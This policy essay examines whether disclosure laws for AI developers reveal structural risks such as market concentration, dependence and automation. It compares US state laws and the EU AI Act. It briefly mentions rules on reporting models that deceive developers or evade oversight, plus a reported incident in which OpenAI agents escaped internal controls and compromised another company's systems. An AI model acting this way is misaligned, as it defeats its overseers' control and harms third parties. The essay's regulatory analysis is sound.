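# Mandatory disclosure by AI developers as a way to monitor structural risks

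## Structural risks and the information needed to see them

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or a statistical agency. Listed companies must report their finances, for example, and drug makers must report side effects. Some governments now place similar duties on AI developers, the companies that train AI models, mostly to learn what a single model might do. Structural risks arise instead from how AI changes markets, institutions and incentives. If most hospitals in a country read scans with the same model, or three firms sell nearly all the AI that businesses use, harm can follow even though every system works as designed and nobody abuses it. Much of the information that would show a structural risk building up is in the records of private companies.

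### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which added structural risk to the two kinds that analysts then mostly discussed, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by making a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic video, to disrupt politics. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The paper's example of structural risk was the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring on the First World War and to widen it. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates structural risk either way, because the trains ran as their builders intended.

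The three kinds of risk suggest different remedies. Stopping one forger prevents one deepfake, and a more careful engineer might have prevented the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a structural risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set off the slide.

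The boundaries between structural risks and other kinds of risk are loose, because an accident can have a structural cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a perspective to take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. In the comments, its author doubted that sorting risks by what "mostly" causes them is worth the confusion.

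A legislator cannot order firms to report on a perspective, however, so a disclosure law has to name outcomes. Four matter most here.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain that AI could increase concentration if it brings increasing returns to scale, which favour companies that are already big.

Users are dependent on an AI system when they could not replace it quickly without serious loss. Dependence often results from concentration, but a firm with a modest share of the whole market may still be the only supplier that, for example, a country's courts can use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial regulation, describes how sensible choices by individual firms create a shared weakness: when a widely used model fails, is biased or has a security hole, every firm that relies on it is affected at once.

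The automation of work, including AI research, is a structural risk where AI makes it steadily more attractive to replace labour with capital. Wages or employment can then fall even if no employer acts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes labour market effects as "systemic risks", a related category that also includes risks to human autonomy.

When developers race, they take risks to keep up with one another that each would avoid if the others slowed down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how current practice could hide racing. Many developers of the most capable models judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline, and that baseline may be a competitor's model. If every release is only slightly riskier than the rival model before it, each one passes while the total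 risk rises.

### Why a safety test would miss them

Most of the tests developers run before releasing a model examine that model on its own. They measure what the model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues distinguish from the risk it poses once people use it. Controlled test environments also cannot account for real-world dynamics, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

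Better tests of a model would not supply the missing information, which is how many organisations rely on it. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals relies on a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage in any year. If every hospital uses a different model and the failures are independent, about one hospital a year has an outage. If all 100 share one model, the average is still one a year, but all the hospitals lose the system together about once in 100 years. A test of the model would give the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on how many hospitals use each model.

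Monitoring after release does not necessarily provide that count. Rao and colleagues limit their study to AI systems and the components around them, leaving out adoption, the spread of models and wider economic trends. This is a reasonable way to keep a technical report manageable, but it means that a firm could follow good monitoring practice in full and still produce no data that a regulator could use to calculate market share.

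### The supply chain and who holds which facts

Four roles matter for deciding whom to ask for information. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on servers and sells access. The application provider builds a product on top of it. The deployer is an organisation that uses the product in its own work.

Duolingo Max, launched in 2023 as a paid version of the language-learning app, shows how these roles are divided. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, use it as an example of an application through which people interact with OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI developed the model and hosts it, perhaps on rented servers. Duolingo is the application provider. A school that assigned the app to its pupils would be a deployer.

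| Role | In this example | Facts within its reach | Facts usually out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | How it trained and tested the model; the terms on which it licenses it | Use on servers that other companies run |
| Host | OpenAI | Volume of requests from each customer; downtime | What each request was for, unless it analyses content that customers expect it to keep private |
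| Application provider | Duolingo | Number of learners; which features they use; how hard it would be to switch models | How many other products rest on the same model |
| Deployer | A school | Changes in staffing and teaching; what would happen if the app stopped | Which model and host lie underneath, unless the provider tells it |

No row is enough by itself. Interviews with companies that sell AI to US public bodies, reported in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), similarly suggest that no single actor has full knowledge of the system. Some interviewees wanted the government's disclosure form to offer standard choices for the underlying model, since "everyone is using GPT".

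Roles also merge and split from product to product. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider of ChatGPT, so it holds nearly all the relevant information except the effects on users. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosted it on its Azure cloud and so held the usage records. In August 2026 IBM began to embed OpenAI models in IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform it uses to deliver consulting to clients. If a bank relies on that platform, OpenAI's accounts may list only IBM as the customer, and a table of OpenAI's sales by sector would count the bank's use under technology. A law that requires disclosure only from developers, or only from hosts, will lead to mistakes of this kind.

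The IBM case comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, the fullest attempt so far to trace such links from outside. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran monthly web searches on 36 model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, covering about 9,700 organisations. Among companies, the best-connected tenth hold about 80 per cent of the ties. The work is impressive, but it also shows the limits of public information. Private deals are missing, and about 80 per cent of the ties, counted month by month, each appear in only one document. Coverage of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026 ranged from "up to $100 billion" to roughly $20 billion. Above all, the map records that one firm supplies another, but not how much it supplies or whether the buyer could manage without the supplier.

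### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort what a government could learn after release into three kinds, and they list sample data points for each.

Integration and model usage information covers which application providers build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how much they use it. The sample items include inference volume (roughly, how much work the model does for customers), both in total and by standard industry code and region, and the number of minutes per month a host was unavailable. Hosts usually hold these figures and can supply them without disclosing anyone's conversations. The figures are most directly relevant to concentration and dependence. The main objection is that a breakdown by sector would show rivals where the gaps in the market are. There is a precedent for such sharing in the UK, where credit card companies already send the national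 statistics office a steady feed of payment records with the names removed (Stein and Dunlop, 2024, *Safe beyond sale*).

Application usage information covers what people use the product for, such as screening job applicants, therapy or medical advice, and whether the application lets the model browse the web or operate other tools. Application providers usually know this. Anonymised chat logs, shared with users' consent, are the most detailed item on the list and have the worst drawbacks. They can expose personal matters, and users who consent may not be typical of those who decline.

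Impact and incident information covers the consequences of AI use, including failures, near misses, refused requests and closed accounts, as well as slower effects on jobs or inequality. Companies can report the incidents they notice, but they have no special insight into slower effects such as unemployment in a region where their model is popular. Stein and colleagues therefore expect observation, such as surveys and economic statistics, to track these effects better than company reports.

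They want governments to connect integration, application and impact data. In hiring, for example, integration data might reveal that most recruitment software in a country runs on one model. Application data would show how many applicants that software screens, and impact data would show whether people with certain names are rejected more often. With all three, an authority can see one bias repeated across a labour market, whereas impact data alone would show only scattered complaints against dozens of employers.

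This scheme is poorly suited to detecting racing because none of the three kinds covers the period before release, when a developer might shorten a test or drop a safeguard to meet a rival's launch date. A law aimed at racing needs separate questions about the developer's internal decisions during that period.

Little of this information reaches governments today. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers often piece together integration data from surveys, public registries and voluntary reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some high-level, anonymised usage statistics. Application data is handled inconsistently, and the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary contributions. There is no standard method for listing the suppliers on which an AI system depends.

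### What open-weight models hide

All of this assumes that somebody runs the model for others and keeps records. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Many users still run such models through a cloud company, which has usage data like any other host. But application providers and private individuals can also run them on their own machines. The hosts are then numerous, small and unknown to any regulator.

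*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of visibility as a basic feature of open release. It states that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe use, adaptation or redistribution. This account has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself.

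Each kind of information is harder to collect. Integration data lack the host's count, and application data are scattered among providers that may never have dealt with the developer. Investigators may be unable to trace a harmful output to its source, because users can remove the markings that would identify the model. The underlying risk remains. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it, and a correction helps only those who choose to install it.

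The gap also distorts market shares calculated from the use that is reported. Suppose hosts report 80 units of use for one closed model and 20 for another, while 100 units of open-weight use go uncounted. The first model's share would appear to be 80 per cent when it is actually 40. An authority could conclude that a market is becoming less competitive when free alternatives are keeping it competitive, or could overlook that half the country's applications use the same downloaded model.

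Nobody knows how large the blind spot is. It should be smaller for the biggest open-weight models, because running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, and many users will rent both from cloud companies that a law can cover. Tse and colleagues also describe closed-model providers' view of downstream use as narrow.

### Two purposes of disclosure

A legislature may want these facts so that an authority can see a risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this reason for reporting harms after release, which it expects to reduce the information asymmetries between government and industry. A legislature may also want to press firms to behave differently, because investors, customers or voters will react to what they read. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies say about AI risk, takes as its model climate reporting, which began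 with measurement, followed by a common framework and then mandates that changed behaviour. The study found that companies almost never mentioned the centralisation of power or competitive dynamics, so such pressure would start with almost no reporting on structural risks.

The main subject here is disclosure that lets an authority see a risk, but disclosure can also put pressure on developers, and the choice between these purposes affects the design of a law. An authority that wants to compute market shares needs exact figures in a common format, and it can receive them in confidence. Putting pressure on developers requires publishing the figures, which can make them less reliable. Stein and colleagues note, for example, that a firm that has to report how many accounts it closed for abuse has a reason to detect less abuse.

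## What current laws make AI developers disclose

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of powerful AI models to disclose a good deal about testing and accidents, but very little about who uses AI, for what and how much. US federal law has no general disclosure requirement like this.

### The common core of the three state laws

California acted first, and as of December 2026 only its duties are in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), as finalized in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was adopted in July 2026, and its duties start in stages over 2027 and 2028.

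The three laws share nearly all their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. A cloud company that only hosts other developers' models has no duties, even though it may hold the best usage data.

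The contents of the reports depend mostly on the definition of catastrophic risk. All three laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

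Structural risks rarely fit this definition. If a model shared by 100 hospitals stopped working for a day and 60 patients died, the outage would not count, because the model would have done none of those three things. Job losses and weakening competition build up without any single incident. The laws also do not treat a fall in share prices as damage.

Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must comply with their frameworks and review them every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These justifications could reveal something about racing between developers,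 since a developer that drops a safeguard because a rival did so must give some reason for the change. However, the laws do not require that reason to mention competitors.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The intended uses are the closest thing to usage data in these reports, but they describe what the developer planned before anyone bought the product. A developer could list "general assistance and coding" without ever reporting that a fifth of its customers turned out to be law firms.

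Other information goes only to the state. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control that injures someone. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get round safeguards in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Large developers also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. All three states exempt both kinds of report from public records requests, but the agencies must publish anonymised incident totals each year.

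| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
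| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
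| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the attorney general of each state can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable, although smaller firms that train frontier models must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

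Developers can redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's code, will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of who owns them. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement need only name owners of 50 per cent or more. A cloud company that owned 20 per cent of a private developer would therefore be named, but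 only until the developer listed its shares. Securities law fills much of this gap, because it generally requires investors with more than 5 per cent of a listed company to identify themselves.

Illinois copied the ownership rule and added an audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has published and followed a framework, as required. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit makes the existing disclosures more reliable but does not expand what they cover. For example, an auditor who noticed that half the state's hospitals relied on one model would have no reason to record it.

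California has since begun to build a supply of auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one setting criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

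Lawyers disagree about how much the California, New York and Illinois laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", whereas *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. The texts support the second view on most points. Whole clauses match word for word, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's 15-day one. Because the laws are so similar, they have the same gaps, and the New York and Illinois laws add little to what California already makes developers disclose.

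California's legislators chose to keep SB 53's scope narrow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy by trusting companies to design their own risk management and then checking their claims. The legislators mentioned competition when they listed the general benefits of transparency at the start of the law, but none of the law's duties requires companies to provide information about it.

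### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That computing threshold is a thousandth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue threshold, so it covers many more developers.

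Every such developer must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation includes details such as the model's design, its licence, and the computing power and energy used in training. The developer must also give application providers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for application providers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

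Information therefore passes from the developer to the application provider. This part of the Act does not require the application provider to tell the developer what it built or how many people use it. The Act also provides for a public register of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the required entry has no field for the underlying model. A researcher could not tell from the register whether all the recruitment tools in it run on the same model.

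#### Systemic risk and how the Act identifies it

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the Act's term for the supply chain.

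This definition comes much closer to structural risk than the American one does. The risk need not come from a single incident, and a flaw that spreads from one model into thousands of products fits the wording well. The Act's preamble mentions disruptions of critical sectors and harm to economic security. The definition's weakness is that it ties risk to advanced capabilities. If every court in a country relied on one model, they would be just as dependent on it even if its capabilities were unremarkable.

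The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria concern the model itself: the number of parameters, the data, the computing power, the types of input and output, and results on tests.

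The two criteria that concern use are the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact on that market when at least 10,000 business users established in the EU have registered for the model. These are the only user counts in the laws described here, so they are the closest precedent for usage reporting.

They are a weak precedent, however, because they are meant to decide which models the stricter rules cover. A developer with 12,000 business users and one with 900,000 both pass the test, so it does not measure their relative size. The largest models usually pass the compute threshold anyway, so the Commission does not need to count their users. A count of registered customers also misses firms that reach a model through another company's product, such as the bank in the earlier IBM example.

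#### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign still have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them.

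The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour). Three of the four closely resemble risks on the American list. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society, which could include concentration or dependence. But the developer initially decides whether such a risk is serious enough to analyse, and it is unlikely to report the popularity of its own products as a danger.

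The code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to the public.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times New York's highest penalty for a single violation. It is too early to judge the regime, because the Commission has had these powers for only four months and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

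The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together bring American regulation closer to the AI Act. That is a fair description of the rules on safety frameworks and incidents, but the state laws have no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on reach.

### The federal position in the United States

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), federal law places no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply in particular cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, can pursue a firm that misleads people about the safety of its products. These rules may not cover a developer that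 finds alarming behaviour in a test, and they would not cover one that quietly became the only supplier to an entire industry.

Pressure for a federal law grew after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped its internal controls and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. On 24 September four senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, put forward a transparency bill. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The Commission, a federal consumer protection agency, also enforces competition law, so it would be better suited than a state emergency office to handle questions about markets.

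The bill competes with many other proposals. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Merken and Scarcella mention a proposal to make companies report attempts by AI to evade human oversight, and another that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable care. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These proposals share the states' focus on dangerous models, while separate bills on workforce reporting deal with jobs. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

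The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and xAI founder Elon Musk. The vice president said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the accord, each company promises to have robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

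The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The accord may improve how a developer manages its models, but a competition authority or statistical agency trying to monitor structural risks would learn nothing from it.

Federal policy could also override state disclosure requirements. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, but SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations urged senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further. In November California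 was still working out how to implement SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* offered the state detailed advice.

### What an authority would learn

Whether these regimes would reveal structural risks depends on whether an authority could use them to find out the developers' market shares, which sectors rely on one model, what work AI is automating, and how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

| Regime | Market shares | Sectors relying on one model | Work being automated | Pace of AI-driven AI research |
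|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | Partly: internal-use risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Partly: owners, but not sales or use | No | No | Partly: internal-use risk summaries |
| Illinois law | Partly: owners, but not sales or use | No | No | Partly: internal-use risk summaries |
| EU AI Act and code | Partly: user counts for classifying models | Partly: reports after serious disruption | No | Partly: reports on how developers use a model |
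| US federal law and accord | No | No | No | No |

None of these regimes requires anyone to report an AI model's sales, prices or volume of use. The revenue test in the state laws covers the whole corporate group, so it shows that Google is large but not how much of its revenue comes from AI. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, but a list of five firms would look the same whether they had equal market shares or one had 96 per cent and the others 1 per cent each.

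The owners' names are still useful to a competition authority. If the same cloud company holds 15 per cent of three private developers, the three may compete less fiercely than unrelated companies would. But the statutes clearly require publication of only the developers' names. They exclude contact details from the published list and do not specify whether it will include the owners.

EU rules reveal some dependence on AI models, but too late to serve as a warning. If a model's failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital network, the AI Office would learn from the incident report that the network relied on it. Neither a near miss nor ten years of smooth service to every hospital in the country would produce such a report. The state laws reveal even less, since they require an incident report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and, in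 some cases, whether internal use was involved.

No regime requires disclosures that give even partial information about the automation of work. Developers need not report which tasks customers use their models for. Deployers know how AI has affected their staff, but they have no duties under these provisions on frontier and general-purpose models. California separately requires developers to document their training data, but this doesn't show how people use the models.

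Of the disclosures that current laws require, the internal-use summaries are the most promising for monitoring structural risks, though they only partly serve that purpose. They are the only regular reports to an American authority about what happens inside the developer, where AI research takes place before any customer is involved. If a developer's models wrote most of the code for their successors, an honest assessment of whether a model could evade oversight would probably discuss how much of that code people still review. If the developer sent such an assessment every three months, the authority could track any decline in human review.

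The law does not guarantee that figure, though. A developer summarises whatever assessment it has made, and the assessment concerns catastrophic risk, not speed. One firm might report the share of code that AI writes, another the number of experiments that AI runs, and a third only its conclusion that the risk is low. An authority could not combine or compare these. *Trust but Verify* lists the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the challenges California still has to respond to.

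The summaries may also stay with an agency that has little use for them. New York's office is allowed to share them with other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois permit agencies to share incident reports but do not mention internal-use summaries, so an emergency agency might hold the best available evidence on research automation while the state's economists never see it.

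The EU's code calls on signatories to tell the AI Office how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This addresses AI research more directly than anything in the state laws. But the description is part of a safety report on one particular model, and signatories don't have to measure how much faster the research has become.

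Regulators could close some of these gaps without a new statute. New York's office can consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final law includes rulemaking power. The office might, for example, require developers to report a standard figure for the share of their research code that AI writes. A rule on sales by sector would be easier to challenge, because any new requirement must be consistent with the act's purpose, and the act's findings concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to add topics. In the EU, the Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII, including those on users, but requiring regular reports of market share would probably take new legislation.

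## What to report to reveal market concentration

### Why AI markets may concentrate

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. If training costs $1 billion and each customer adds $10 in running costs, a developer with 10 million customers spends $110 per customer, while one with 100 million spends $20.

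Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. In October 2026 the company filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, about 15 per cent of that revenue, on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 60 per cent, on computing for research and future models, a cost that does not rise with each new customer.

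Limited access to AI chips is another barrier to new firms. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites reports that some developers waited months for servers with these chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

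Users can also strengthen a leading developer's position. Developers refine their models with people's rankings of answers. A popular product can supply more of this feedback, which improves the next version and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek expect such effects to grow as businesses use AI more.

The record since 2023 is evidence against the strictest version of the argument. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue that year at $41 million, but it reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers turned to DeepSeek and Moonshot, Chinese developers known for open-weight models, and that this shift pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. SpaceX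 and Meta have also joined the leading developers.

The market could still have only four or five important suppliers. SpaceX and Meta were already among the world's richest companies, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026. Vipra and Korinek allowed for a small number of leading producers instead of one, and they expected intense competition among less capable models. The evidence so far suggests that a well-funded challenger can overtake the leader, but there is little evidence on whether a poorly funded one can.

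Concentration can have both harms and benefits. A few dominant developers could charge more and influence their regulators, and many users would rely on the same models. But Vipra and Korinek point out that developers facing less competition might release products more slowly and spend more on safety. An authority can therefore use a measure of concentration to decide where to look, but it still has to work out whether anyone is worse off.

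### Revenue and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of every firm in a market. A market with one firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, while one with ten equal firms has an HHI of 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same HHI, which is often easier to picture.

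Suppose three developers report revenue of 50, 50 and 20. Developer A counts everything customers pay for its models, including sales through cloud companies. Developer B counts only its own share of such sales. Developer C sells everything directly. If B switches to A's method, its revenue rises to 70.

| Developer | Revenue as reported | Share | Share squared | Revenue with all partner sales | Share | Share squared |
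|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 41.7% | 1,736 | 50 | 35.7% | 1,276 |
| B | 50 | 41.7% | 1,736 | 70 | 50.0% | 2,500 |
| C | 20 | 16.7% | 278 | 20 | 14.3% | 204 |
| Total | 120 | 100% | 3,750 | 140 | 100% | 3,980 |

The index rises by about 230 points, even though no customer has bought anything different. The market now looks like it has 2.5 equal firms instead of 2.7, and B goes from joint leader to holding half the market.

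OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but the figure was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI had given investors the higher number so that they could compare it with Anthropic.

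Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. In early September, Axios put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. OpenAI's is $50 billion under one method and $70 billion under the other, so the method determines which company ranks first, although the figures come from slightly different weeks.

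The choice of method affects OpenAI's revenue more than Anthropic's because OpenAI keeps so little of these sales. Semafor reports that OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through a cloud partner. If that rate applied to all the disputed sales, customers would have paid $25 billion, of which OpenAI counted $5 billion. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by only 6 to 10 per cent if it adopted the narrower method.

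A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report what the final customer paid for each partner sale and how much each company kept. The customer's payment shows how much of the market runs on each developer's models, and the split shows who earns the money. The report should also name the developer and the host. Otherwise, if Microsoft reported the whole $25 billion as its own AI sales and OpenAI reported its $5 billion, an authority that added the two would count $5 billion twice.

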